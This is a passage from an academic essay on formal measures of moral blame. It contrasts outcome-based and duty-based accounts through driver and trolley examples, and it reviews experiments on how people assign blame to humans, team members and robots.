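Nora deserves more blame than Emil if blame depends only on outcomes, because only she could have prevented the crash, but Emil deserves more if it depends on duties, because only he broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose the outcome-based approach because it gives "clear and practical guidance", at least when we can estimate what would have happened otherwise. They also mention the common objection that duties are too rigid, since avoiding a crash may matter more than keeping to the speed limit. Still, they want their measure to complement duty-based approaches rather than replace them. A modeller who agrees still has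 to work out how to combine the two.

### One death or the whole act

Outcome-based measures can also give conflicting results. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, an agent who diverts the trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, but a measure based on lost value assigns the agent no blame. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever yields −1 and leaving it alone yields −5, so pulling it loses no value.

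| | Pulls the lever | Leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness for the one death | 1 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness for the five deaths | 0 | 1 |
| Lost value | 0 | 4 |

Both calculations start from the same differences in probability. Pulling the lever raises the man's probability of death by 1 and lowers that of each of the five by 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula replaces negative differences with 0 for each outcome separately, so the five lives saved cannot offset the man's death. Lost value adds up the differences before replacing a negative total with 0. If $i$ runs over the six people, $a$ is pulling the lever and $a'$ is leaving it alone, the two calculations are

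$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,P_a(i) - P_{a'}(i)\bigr) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\Bigl(0,\,\sum_i \bigl[P_a(i) - P_{a'}(i)\bigr]\Bigr) = 0$$

The two numbers are useful for different purposes. The man's widow can reasonably ask who brought about his death, and the answer is the signalman, even if everyone approves of what he did. A railway company that wants to know whether the signalman chose well should look at the whole act. Judging his choice by the highest score for any single outcome would be a mistake, because that score is 1 whether or not he pulls the lever.

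Neither calculation distinguishes killing someone from letting someone die. If there is one person on each track, pulling the lever and leaving it alone both have a lost value of 0, and the agent's blameworthiness for the resulting death is 1 either way. Many people would say that he should leave the lever alone, because the person on the side track was safe until he intervened. A duty not to kill that is stronger than the duty to rescue would explain this judgment, but the probabilities and the number of deaths do not.

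### Intention and double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a moral rule that permits some harmful acts and forbids others with the same results. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an act is permissible if its good effects outweigh its bad ones, and the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means. In the plain trolley problem, the agent intends to save the five and does not intend the man's death, so the agent may pull the lever.

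The verdict is less clear in the loop version, where the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. The doctrine then forbids pulling the lever if being hit by a trolley is itself a bad effect, but permits it if only the death counts as bad. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death and the doctrine forbids pulling the lever. The verdict therefore depends on a modelling choice that has nothing to do with the agent's conduct.

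Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a version in which the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people. Fifteen people die if the agent leaves the lever alone, and one dies if he pulls it. The agent would pull the lever to save the five even if the man's death were already settled, and to stop the bomber even if the five were already safe. He would have no reason to pull it only if both outcomes were settled, so he intends both the man's death and the survival of the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner welcome this result, and it seems right as a description of what he intends. But the doctrine as stated then forbids him to pull the lever, although the case for pulling it is stronger than before. A defender of the doctrine would need a separate rule about people who are themselves a threat.

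The doctrine does not avoid cardinal utilities either. Suppose pulling a lever is certain to break a bystander's leg as a side effect and has a 0.05 chance of saving a life. To decide whether the good effect outweighs the bad one, we have to know whether a death is more than twenty times as bad as a broken leg. The doctrine also gives only a yes or a no, so if two agents both fail its test, we cannot use it to decide which of them is more to blame.

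### How much luck should count

Emil's case involves luck as well as rules. When he ran the stop sign, he could not have known that the crash was unavoidable. At an ordinary junction, running a stop sign might raise the probability of a crash from 0.001 to 0.05, while keeping to the speed limit does not raise it. If we score the drivers by what they should have expected, Emil gets 0.049 for the crash and Nora gets 0. An outcome-based measure then gives the same verdict as the duty-based one, without using a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues reach the opposite verdict because they calculate what each driver could have achieved given the actual situation.

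A stop sign on an open plain, where Emil can see a mile of empty road in each direction, is a better test of whether rules matter in themselves. If he runs it, the expected harm is practically zero, and so is any score based on harm. Someone who still blames him must think that the violation itself deserves some blame.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases where we judge people for things that depend partly on factors beyond their control. Heitzig and Hiller cite him to support their verdict on the person who fires a gun that may be empty, and they treat a stone-thrower the same way if he does not know whether somebody else has already broken the window. In another of their examples, a stranger is drowning and the only person nearby finishes an ice cream before helping. If the delay has a 0.3 chance of making a rescue impossible, their risk function scores the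 delay 0.3, even if the stranger survives.

Nagel's argument supports them only up to a point. He warned that consistently applying the condition of control "threatens to erode most of the moral assessments we find it natural to make". People do not control the situations they face any more than they control the results of their acts. Nora could have prevented a crash only because Emil happened to arrive at the same moment, and someone who never passes a drowning stranger cannot delay in rescuing one. Scoring people by expected outcomes removes luck in how things turn out but not luck in the situations they face.

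Scoring people by actual outcomes changes who gets the blame more than it changes the total. Suppose 1,000 drivers each run a stop sign with a 0.05 chance of causing a crash. If we score each driver by that risk, the total is 50. If we instead give a score of 1 to each driver who causes a crash, the total will still be around 50, but about 950 drivers who did the same thing will score 0. That looks unfair as a judgement of the drivers, though it may be a sensible way to decide who pays for the damage.

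Even an assessor who cares only about risk should give some weight to outcomes, because they are evidence of how great the risk was. Suppose half of the drivers who run the sign are attentive and have a 0.01 chance of causing a crash, while the other half are distracted and have a 0.09 chance. The assessor cannot tell them apart. After a crash, the probability that the driver was distracted is 0.9, so the average risk is 0.082. If there was no crash, the average risk is about 0.048. The assessor should therefore assign more blame to the driver who crashed, unless a recording shows how attentive both drivers were, in which case the crash provides no further evidence of the risk.

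Triantafyllou and colleagues also exclude luck in an agent's own choices, because they score policies rather than single acts. An agent that tosses a coin at every stop sign to decide whether to stop gets the same blame whichever way the coin lands. But the agent breaks a rule against running stop signs only when it fails to stop.

### Putting a price on a violation

A defender of outcome-based measures can reply that a broken rule can itself count as a bad outcome, as in the earlier example of the broken promise. The philosopher James Dreier described this approach in 1993, and *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes his description. Triantafyllou and colleagues' framework allows this approach because a reward can depend on the agents' actions as well as on the state of the world. In their gridworld, for example, each intervention by the second agent deducts 0.05 from the reward.

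We can test the reply on the two drivers. Let a crash cost 10, let speeding cut its probability from 1 to 0.1, and let each violation cost $r$. What the drivers actually did has an expected value of $-10-r$, because the crash was certain and Emil ran the sign. If only Nora had acted differently, by speeding, the value would have been $-1-2r$. If only Emil had, by stopping, it would have been −10. Their marginal contributions are therefore

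$$(-1-2r) - (-10-r) = 9 - r \quad\text{for Nora, and}\quad -10 - (-10-r) = r \quad\text{for Emil}$$

These are also their Shapley values, because together they could have recovered exactly $9$. If $r$ is above 9, speeding is no longer worthwhile and Nora's blame is 0. The last column of the table gives the probability of a crash that would be exactly as bad as one violation.

| Cost of a violation ($r$) | Nora's blame | Emil's blame | Equivalent chance of a crash |
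|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 90% |

Emil is more to blame only if $r$ exceeds 4.5. Setting $r = 5$ gives the intended ranking, but it also makes one violation as bad as a 50 per cent chance of a crash. Suppose a driver is waiting at a stop sign when a lorry with failing brakes comes up behind her, and she could get out of its way by driving across the junction before she is allowed to. With $r = 5$, she should stay where she is unless the chance of a crash is above 50 per cent, which hardly anyone would accept. Nora also still gets 4 units of blame for obeying the law. To clear her completely, we would have to treat a violation as at least as bad as a 90 per cent chance of a crash.

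Changing the other numbers does not help much. If a crash counts as 1,000 instead of 10, $r$ has to exceed 450, which is still equivalent to a 45 per cent chance of a crash. If we keep the crash at 10 but give the two violations separate values, those values have to add up to more than 9 for Emil to be more to blame. A modeller who counts speeding as only 1 must then count running a stop sign as more than 8, which is equivalent to more than an 80 per cent chance of a crash.

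In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a penalty for violations can lower Nora's blame for the crash but cannot raise Emil's. If speeding would carry a penalty of 5 because it breaks the law, and $N = 10$, her score for the crash falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Emil's score stays at 0 for any $r$ because his $\delta$ for the crash is 0. To blame him, we have to score a different outcome, "somebody runs the stop sign", for which his $\delta$ is 1.

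### Whose violations count

Duties often concern one's own conduct in particular, which a shared reward function cannot represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing* gives an example in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise counts as −5, the total is −10 if Abe keeps his promise and −5 if he breaks it. A lost-value measure would therefore assign him blame for keeping it. Most people think he should keep his promise and that Bert and Carl are responsible for theirs. Brown cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for this kind of duty, a "side constraint", which limits what a person may do even to reduce the total number of violations.

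We could give each person their own utilities instead. If Abe counts his own broken promise as −5 and anyone else's as −2, keeping his promise yields −4 and breaking it yields −5, so he is right to keep it. But a measure that divides the group's loss needs a single number to divide, and now there isn't one. When Abe keeps his promise and the other two break theirs, the loss compared with everyone keeping their promises is 4 by Abe's utilities and 7 by Bert's. This is less of a problem for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's individual score, since each agent can have a separate utility function.

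Brown argues that duties of this kind also mark a limit of Dreier's recipe. He defines consequentialism as the claim that the right acts are exactly those with the best outcomes, according to one complete ranking of possible worlds. He then proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: two people who face the same options may do the same things.
- No moral dilemmas: there is always some permissible option.
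- Dominance: if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong when both are available, $y$ is never right in any situation that includes $x$.

Side constraints are incompatible with agent neutrality. If I violate a constraint in one world and you violate it in another, I should choose the world with your violation and you should choose the world with mine.

Absolute prohibitions can violate the condition against dilemmas, because a person may be unable to avoid breaking one of them. A lost-value measure cannot represent such a dilemma, since the best available act always has a loss of 0, but scores for single outcomes can. The agent in the trolley problem gets a score of 1 whether one person dies or five do. Under Heitzig and Hiller's risk function, humanity is fully responsible for either choice when it does not know whether warming or an ice age is coming.

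Dominance rules out standards that count an act as right when it is good enough. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the first two are right and the third is wrong. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 is still available. No ranking of outcomes gives these verdicts. We probably need a standard like this to clear Ruth, who saved one child from a fire and did not go back for the other. Choosing better utilities will not clear her as long as the measure compares what she did with the best she could have done.

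### Duties that have no price

Many people think that some duties must never be traded off against anything else. Suppose a modeller holds that violating such a duty is worse than any number of crashes. If all results are certain and the number of crashes has an upper limit, ordinary numbers can represent this view. With at most 100 crashes and a penalty of 10 for each, a violation can have a penalty of 1,001. Under uncertainty, though, a one in a thousand chance of a violation has an expected penalty of only 1.001, which is less than the penalty for one certain crash, so minimising the expected penalty can mean risking a violation to avoid a crash.

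To avoid this, the modeller may insist that even the slightest risk of a violation is worse than a crash. That preference breaks the continuity axiom. Here the best outcome is neither a crash nor a violation, the middle one is a crash, and the worst is a violation. A gamble that leads to a violation with probability $p$ and otherwise to the best outcome is better than the crash if $p$ is 0 and worse for any larger $p$. Continuity requires some $p$ at which the gamble and the crash are equally good, but no such $p$ exists.

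No real number can represent such a duty. If the best outcome has utility 0 and the crash −10, the utility $v$ of a violation must satisfy

$$p\,v < -10 \quad\text{for every } p > 0$$

At $p = 0.001$, $v$ must be below −10,000, and at $p = 0.000001$ it must be below −10 million. The bound falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no real number is low enough. Setting $v$ to minus infinity satisfies the condition, but then a one in a million chance of a violation has the same expected utility as a certain one, and we can no longer say that the careful driver did better than the reckless one.

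An absolute duty that applies to the slightest risk would also forbid most of ordinary life. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of driving to the shops for chocolate, which imposes a low risk of serious harm on everyone the driver passes. One response is to apply the duty only if the chance of violating it exceeds some threshold. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) discuss a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can stop him only by shooting him, and we do not know whether he is acting on purpose. Suppose we may shoot an attacker but must never kill an innocent person, and we may ignore a chance of innocence below 5 per cent. We may then shoot a skier who has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent.

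But if there are two such skiers on different slopes, with independent chances of innocence, the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8 per cent. We may therefore shoot either one but not both. A blame score based on the threshold would be 0 for either shot alone and positive for the two together, so it would depend on whether we describe the shootings as two acts or one. A weighting function that ignored tiny risks to drivers likewise depended on how finely we divide the cases. Ignoring small chances is nevertheless a popular solution. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists eight works that use it to let absolute theories give guidance under risk.

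A theory can also keep ordinary utilities while denying that minor harms can ever add up to a violation. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* defends absolute moral priorities with orthodox expected utility theory. For example, suppose $n$ minor delays have a total disutility of $5(1 - 0.5^n)$ and a violation has a disutility of 10. One delay has a disutility of 2.5, two have 3.75, and the total never exceeds 5, so preventing delays can't justify a certain violation, however many delays there are. But a 0.1 chance of a violation has an expected disutility of only 1, so a driver may accept it to spare somebody a single delay. Continuity holds because the duty is absolute only when the probability of a violation is high enough, which in this example means at least 0.5. The disadvantage is that after the first ten delays, an eleventh person's delay adds almost nothing to the total, although that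 person finds it just as annoying.

### Constraints, ranked criteria and separate scores

If a single utility function cannot do justice to rules, a modeller can keep rules and outcomes apart in several ways.

We can apply constraints first, removing every act that breaks a rule and then comparing what people did with the best of the remaining acts. For the two drivers, the best lawful plan is for Nora to keep to the limit and for Emil to stop. The crash would still have happened under that plan, so neither driver is to blame for it, and Emil is to blame only for running the sign. This seems to describe the case better than any row of the table. In the trolley problem, however, a constraint against killing rules out pulling the lever, so an agent who lets five people die scores 0. He would also score 0 if the side track held only a parked car and the constraint were against damaging property,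 a result few people would accept. The method also fails when every available act breaks some rule, because no acts remain for comparison.

Rules can depend on outcomes too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rule-utilitarians judge an act by whether it accords with the code of rules that would produce the most well-being if nearly everyone accepted it. A code that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and keep to speed limits presumably prevents many more crashes than it causes, so Emil violated the best code and Nora did not. The best code would also make exceptions, for instance for the driver with the lorry behind her, and Nora's case might be one of them. But the more exceptions the code makes, the closer it comes to requiring whatever act has the best outcome. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought turning to rules was an unsatisfactory way to reconcile utilitarianism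 with common moral opinion, because much of utilitarianism's appeal lies in judging acts by their outcomes.

Ranked criteria give rules absolute priority without removing any options. We compare acts first by the probability of a violation and use expected harm only to break ties. Each act has a pair of numbers, which we compare as in alphabetical order, so philosophers call this lexical priority. By this standard Nora was right not to speed, and Emil is to blame because he could have avoided a violation. We can calculate Shapley values for each number in the pair, since both are additive.

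But ties in the first number are rare, so the second would hardly ever matter. Suppose a driver can choose between two roads. The first carries a one in a million chance of a violation and gets a patient to hospital in time. The second carries a 0.99 in a million chance and does not get the patient there in time. Lexical priority selects the second road. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) defends lexical theories against this kind of criticism by combining multidimensional utilities with permission to ignore very small risks. If the driver may ignore both risks, she can take the road that saves the patient, but it is again difficult to say which risks are small enough to ignore.

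Separate scores require the fewest assumptions. With Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula and no costs, the results are as follows:

| Outcome scored | Nora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| There is a crash | 0.9 | 0 |
| Somebody runs the stop sign | 0 | 1 |

This is probably the most natural way for outcomes and duties to complement each other. Someone who wants to prevent further crashes can look at the first row, and a traffic court can look at the second. The table alone does not show which driver is more to blame overall. If we rank them by multiplying the crash score by 10 and the violation score by $r$, Nora gets 9 and Emil gets $r$, so he is more to blame only if $r$ exceeds 9. The threshold was 4.5 before because the weight given to speeding also counted in Nora's favour. An assessor who wants a single ranking therefore has to choose how much weight to give violations and decide whether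 obeying the law reduces Nora's blame for the crash.

### Whether the distinction survives

Calling a measure consequentialist may seem pointless if we can write any duty into a utility function. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that we can restate any plausible moral theory in this way. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, quotes Dreier's statement of the thesis, that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent". In other words, for each plausible moral view, some consequentialist theory agrees with it about which acts are right.

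Portmore, Dreier and Brown draw different conclusions about restating moral theories as forms of consequentialism. Portmore restates theories to keep what he finds attractive in consequentialism without the repugnant verdicts of utilitarianism. Dreier (2011), in *In Defense of Consequentializing*, concludes that the distinction between consequentialist and duty-based theories is empty, because a duty-based theory and its restatement differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. Brown denies that we can restate every theory, since some violate his three conditions. Defenders of the thesis that we can may give up agent neutrality and rank worlds differently for different people. Brown replies that they have then abandoned the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise.

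Dreier's comparison with temperature is less convincing when two theories explain the same verdicts differently. The encyclopedia's example is a theory on which lying is wrong because God forbids it. We can restate it by ranking every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which the agent obeys all the commandments. The verdicts are the same, but on the restated theory lying is wrong because its outcome ranks lower. A believer could accept the first explanation and reject the second. Conversely, we could restate utilitarianism as a theory about respect by assuming that the most respectful act is always the one that maximises happiness.

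Other philosophers restate theories for convenience. Seth Lazar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, writes that "my interest in consequentializing is purely instrumental". He starts from duty-based verdicts about cases under certainty, represents them with a ranking of outcomes, and uses decision theory to work out what the duties require under risk. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the main rivals to consequentialism. But they find that some variants fit less easily, so decision theory is not necessarily neutral between ethical theories. Smith and Jackson are more pessimistic, because their skier example shows that absolute duties run into problems as soon as we are unsure who is innocent.

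Lazar's method needs more than the original verdicts. Suppose a theory implies only that, when everything is certain, running a stop sign is worse than being late and less bad than a crash. If a crash has a disutility of 10 and running the sign has a disutility of $r$, any $r$ between the disutility of being late and 10 fits this ranking. Whether a driver may run the sign to avoid a 30 per cent chance of a crash depends on whether $r$ is below 3, which the theory does not settle. The modeller has to add a judgement about risk, and it is then hard to say whether the result comes from the duty or from that judgement.

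A measure of blame needs more than an answer to the debate about which acts are right, because theories that agree on that answer can disagree about how much to blame people. For any $r$ between 0 and 9, the best plan for the two drivers is that Nora speeds and Emil stops, but Nora is more to blame when $r$ is below 4.5 and Emil is more to blame when it is above 4.5.

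## How people assign blame to humans and machines

If we asked people whom they blame for the crash and most blamed Emil more than Nora, a measure that puts more blame on Nora would misdescribe ordinary judgement. It could still be right about who deserves more blame, because a majority can be unfair or confused.

How much such a result matters depends on the measure's purpose. Heitzig and Hiller say they are not trying to describe how people ascribe responsibility, so no survey could refute their functions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner claim that their definitions give insight into commonsense intuitions, so evidence that people's judgements follow a different pattern would count against that claim.

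### Beliefs, desires and results

Two men drive home drunk in the snow. One hits a tree and the other hits a girl. Cushman (2008) notes in *Crime and punishment* that in Massachusetts the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison, although both seem to have behaved equally badly.

To find out what such judgements depend on, Cushman wrote stories like one about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and either believes that the heat will burn it or does not. The partner then either suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight versions of this story and of seven others. Volunteers on a public website each read one version of every story and answered one type of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 people for each type. The table shows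 how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief explained more than twice as much of the variation in blame as the actual outcome did, which is evidence against the assumption that blame depends only on outcomes. These figures fit Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula better, because $\delta$ depends on what the agent believed. The formula ignores desire, but their separate definition of intention could account for desire.

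The effect of the result is harder to explain, because Jenny's $\delta$ is the same whether or not her partner lets go. Participants may have thought that she should have known that metal conducts heat, but that would raise her $\delta$ in both versions. The formula could explain the difference only if people concluded from the burn that the risk had been obvious.

The percentages apply to these stories and might change if the accidents were fatal. Each story had only two possible results, so the percentages also do not show whether blame depends on how bad the harm is.

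In another experiment, Cushman changed the versions in which Jenny does no harm so that her partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. People assigned less blame and punishment to an agent who had tried to cause harm in these versions than in those where nobody got hurt. Whether the agent had caused the harm now explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame.

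Cushman proposes that people make two separate assessments. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's mental state. When no harm occurs, there is no cause to look for, so their judgment depends mainly on the second assessment. When something else caused the harm, the first assessment leads them to clear the agent.

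Neither of the simplest measures reproduces this difference. Jenny's $\delta$ is the same in both versions, and she scores 0 on the $1/(1+k)$ rule in both because she caused no burn. But it is hard to see why someone who tries to injure her partner should deserve less blame because the partner then has an unrelated accident, so a measure may be better here for not matching people's judgements.

Cushman also found that the effects of belief, desire and result on blame were largely additive in the first experiment. This conclusion treats the seven-point scale as an interval scale. Suppose the average rating is 1 when Jenny neither expects nor causes a burn, 3 when she does one of these, and 5 when she does both. Belief then adds 2 points with or without a burn. If we relabel the 5 as a 7, the ratings keep their order, but belief now adds 4 points when there is a burn. Experiments on blame therefore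 must assume something about the scale of people's answers, just as the formal measures do about their scores.

Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe the agent's mind as the most direct and best-studied route by which mental states affect moral judgement. They add that the victim's consent, capacity for suffering and perceived deservingness matter. A utility function can easily include suffering, but to reflect consent it has to treat the same injury as a different outcome when the victim agreed to the risk.

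People also judge killing to be worse than letting die, and harm used as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, even when the results are the same (Cushman and Young, 2011). Neither $\delta$ nor lost value captures the first distinction. Cushman and Young provide evidence that the first distinction arises mainly from judgements about causation, while the second arises from judgements about intention. If so, a measure might match ordinary judgement without a separate rule against killing, by using a notion of causation that gives acts more weight than omissions.

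### Counting lives

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) tested how people respond to the number of lives at stake in a trolley problem. The 100 participants, recruited online, read that a man called Hank had thrown a switch to divert a trolley. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track.

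People were more likely to find Hank's act permissible when he saved more lives and sacrificed fewer. They were less willing to accept killing the brother than killing a stranger to save the same number of lives. These are judgments of permissibility, and Cushman's results suggest that people judge blame differently.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the answers with a model that gives a weight of 0.8 to whether Hank seems to have intended harm and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the data. The part that counts lives predicts the proportion who will approve as

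$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. It gives 0.57 for saving two people at the cost of one, and 0.77 for saving five at the cost of one. It makes no distinction between killing a stranger and killing a brother, so it cannot explain the participants' answers alone.

The formula treats lives as a cardinal quantity, but people's growing approval as Hank saves more lives requires only ordinal utility. Suppose we value one life at 1, two lives at 2 and five lives at 3. The two values of $\Delta$ are then 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 4. If we also replace the curve with one that passes through 0.57 at 1 and 0.77 at 2, the predictions stay the same. Any other numbers that keep the cases in the same order would also work if we adjusted the curve to match.

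In the model, Hank's brother also counts as much as 30 strangers if Hank follows a norm of valuing loved ones more. The experiment never put the brother on one track and more than five strangers on the other, so the figure of 30 depends heavily on how the model represents random variation in Hank's choices, even though it looks like a cardinal measurement. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) similarly model moral learning as working out how much weight to give other people's utilities. They assume that utilities are cardinal and comparable between people but do not test whether people treat them that way.

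A better test would check whether people's trade-offs are consistent. Suppose people think a nurse who carelessly exposes a patient to a 0.6 chance of losing a finger is as much to blame as one who carelessly exposes a patient to a 0.2 chance of losing a hand. If blame is proportional to expected loss, losing a hand must be three times as bad as losing a finger. If their answers to a second question imply that losing an arm is twice as bad as losing a hand, they should blame a nurse equally for a 0.6 chance of a lost finger and a 0.1 chance of a lost arm. Consistent answers to many such questions would be evidence that cardinal utilities guide blame. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

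The case involving Hank's brother also provides some indirect evidence about the mitigating effect of cost. Participants thought it highly impermissible for Hank to kill two strangers to save one stranger, but permissible to kill two to save his brother. If losing a brother counts as a cost, the mitigation factor explains the difference, because Hank would have lost much more by leaving the switch alone in the second case.

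But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain the same answers through intention. If Hank kills two strangers to save one, people suspect he wanted to kill them, but if the one he saves is his brother, he has an obvious innocent motive. Participants also approved less of saving the brother as the number of people sacrificed grew. The blameworthiness formula, with $N$ fixed, gives Hank the same score for each victim's death regardless of the number of victims. To reproduce the decline in approval, a modeller would have to add up the scores or increase $N$ with the number of victims. An experiment would be easier to interpret if it varied only how much the agent would lose by choosing the better act.

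### Responsibility in teams

The $1/(1+k)$ rule is easy to test with games that a team either wins or loses. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) includes a team of four that wins if C, D and at least one of A and B succeed at a task. If all four fail, two changes are needed before A's success would matter, so A scores 1/3. If C succeeds and the others fail, only one change is needed and A scores 1/2. If B succeeds and the others fail, three changes are needed and A scores 1/4.

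Participants did blame A more when C succeeded than when B succeeded. Three players failed in each case, so dividing blame equally among those who failed cannot explain the difference. But when all four failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the rule gives all four the same score.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, attribute this to how critical each player was before the game. C and D were indispensable, whereas A and B could stand in for each other. To test this, they asked 40 people recruited online to rate player A's responsibility in nine sets of four team results. The $1/(1+k)$ rule alone correlated at 0.77 with the ratings. Combining it with a measure of how critical A was raised the correlation to 0.90.

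The rule went wrong most clearly for teams of four in which everyone failed. If one success would have been enough to win, any player could have changed the result, so A scores 1. If all four had to succeed, A scores 1/4. Yet participants held A more responsible in the second case. People seem to judge a failure partly by the role the player had beforehand. Ordinary judgements thus appear to mix the forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility that Heitzig and Hiller keep apart. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, also find a close link between how critical people think group members are and how they think about responsibility.

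Responsibility can also vary between people whose conduct made the same difference. Lagnado and colleagues describe an earlier game in which four players estimated the number of triangles in a picture. In one version, the team lost if anybody was off by more than two. Participants assigned more blame to a player who was off by four than to one who was off by three, although both had missed the same threshold. Chockler and Halpern had a similar intuition about the person who left the heavier load of garbage on the porch.

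These experiments suggest that people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among a team, although Triantafyllou and colleagues' efficiency property would require them to. But the participants in the 2013 experiment rated only player A, so they never had to consider a total. They might have answered differently if asked to divide 100 points among all the players.

The ratings also give some evidence about the shape of the rule, which mattered when we averaged committee members' scores. In one set of results, where A was equally critical throughout, A's average rating was 48 when $k$ was 2, 58 when $k$ was 1, and 82 or 90 in the two cases where $k$ was 0. The rating therefore rose by about 10 points as $k$ fell from 2 to 1, and by 28 points, averaging the last two cases, as $k$ fell from 1 to 0. Under the $1/(1+k)$ rule, the second rise would be three times as large as the first,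 while under a straight line such as $1 - k/6$ the two would be equal. The results favour the original rule if people use the rating scale evenly, though individual ratings varied a lot.

### Expectations about people

Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, tested whether responsibility also depends on what an act reveals about a person. In one of their examples, the Democrats support a bill that needs all five committee members' votes. Allie, a Democrat, and Dalia, a Republican, vote against it, and it fails. Each scores 1/2 on the $1/(1+k)$ rule. But Allie's vote is more surprising, so their model predicts that people will hold her more responsible.

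In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online read descriptions of 27 committee votes and rated how surprising and how important one member's vote was. A model that predicted each vote from the member's party and the other members' votes correlated at 0.98 with the surprise ratings. Importance ratings depended on more than whether a vote was decisive. Participants rated a decisive vote 22 points more important on a 100-point scale when one vote was enough and only one person voted in favour than when all five votes were needed and everyone voted in favour.

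These ratings fit the $1/(1+k)$ rule less well. Importance fell by 20 points from decisive votes ($k = 0$) to votes with $k = 1$, and by another 32 points from $k = 1$ to $k = 4$. The rule predicts a larger first drop, whereas a linear decline would make the second drop three times the first, so the observed pattern lies between the two. This may be partly because the number of people who voted for the winning side also varied.

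The surprise and importance ratings accurately predicted how much responsibility participants in a second experiment assigned to committee members. In two further experiments on moral issues, such as whether to introduce corporal punishment in schools, importance had more influence on judgements of responsibility, while surprise had more influence on judgements of wrongfulness. This resembles Cushman's finding that results matter more for blame than for wrongness.

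Allie's higher rating is a problem for any measure based only on the difference someone made. A default might help, because a Democrat's expected vote differs from a Republican's, but surprise does not always increase responsibility. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) found that an unexpected act can earn more or less credit, depending on whether it suggests that the person will do well or badly in future. *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023), a later study of animated social scenes, explained responsibility judgments by combining what would have happened otherwise with what the agent seemed to intend. Both studies suggest that people care about outcomes but also use conduct as evidence about the person.

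### The same choice by a machine

People can blame a human and a machine differently for the same choice with the same outcome, which suggests that blame does not depend only on outcomes. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported two online experiments with 316 participants. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could divert a runaway train carrying four miners, but doing so would kill another miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought diverting it was permissible.

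In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle and colleagues confirm part of this with a much larger set of 13 studies and 7,670 participants, including comparisons between Japan and the United States. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots, but they blamed humans less than robots for declining to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

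The mitigation factor could produce this pattern. Suppose killing the one miner would have an emotional cost of 4 for the repairman and no cost for the robot, and $N = 10$. If they do nothing, the repairman scores 0.6 for the four deaths and the robot scores 1. If they divert the train, each scores 1 for the one death, because doing nothing would have had no cost. The human's and robot's scores therefore differ only for inaction. Malle and colleagues similarly suggest that people excuse a human, but not a robot, who faces an impossible decision, though they found only mixed evidence for this. People may instead think the difference between killing and letting die matters more for humans.

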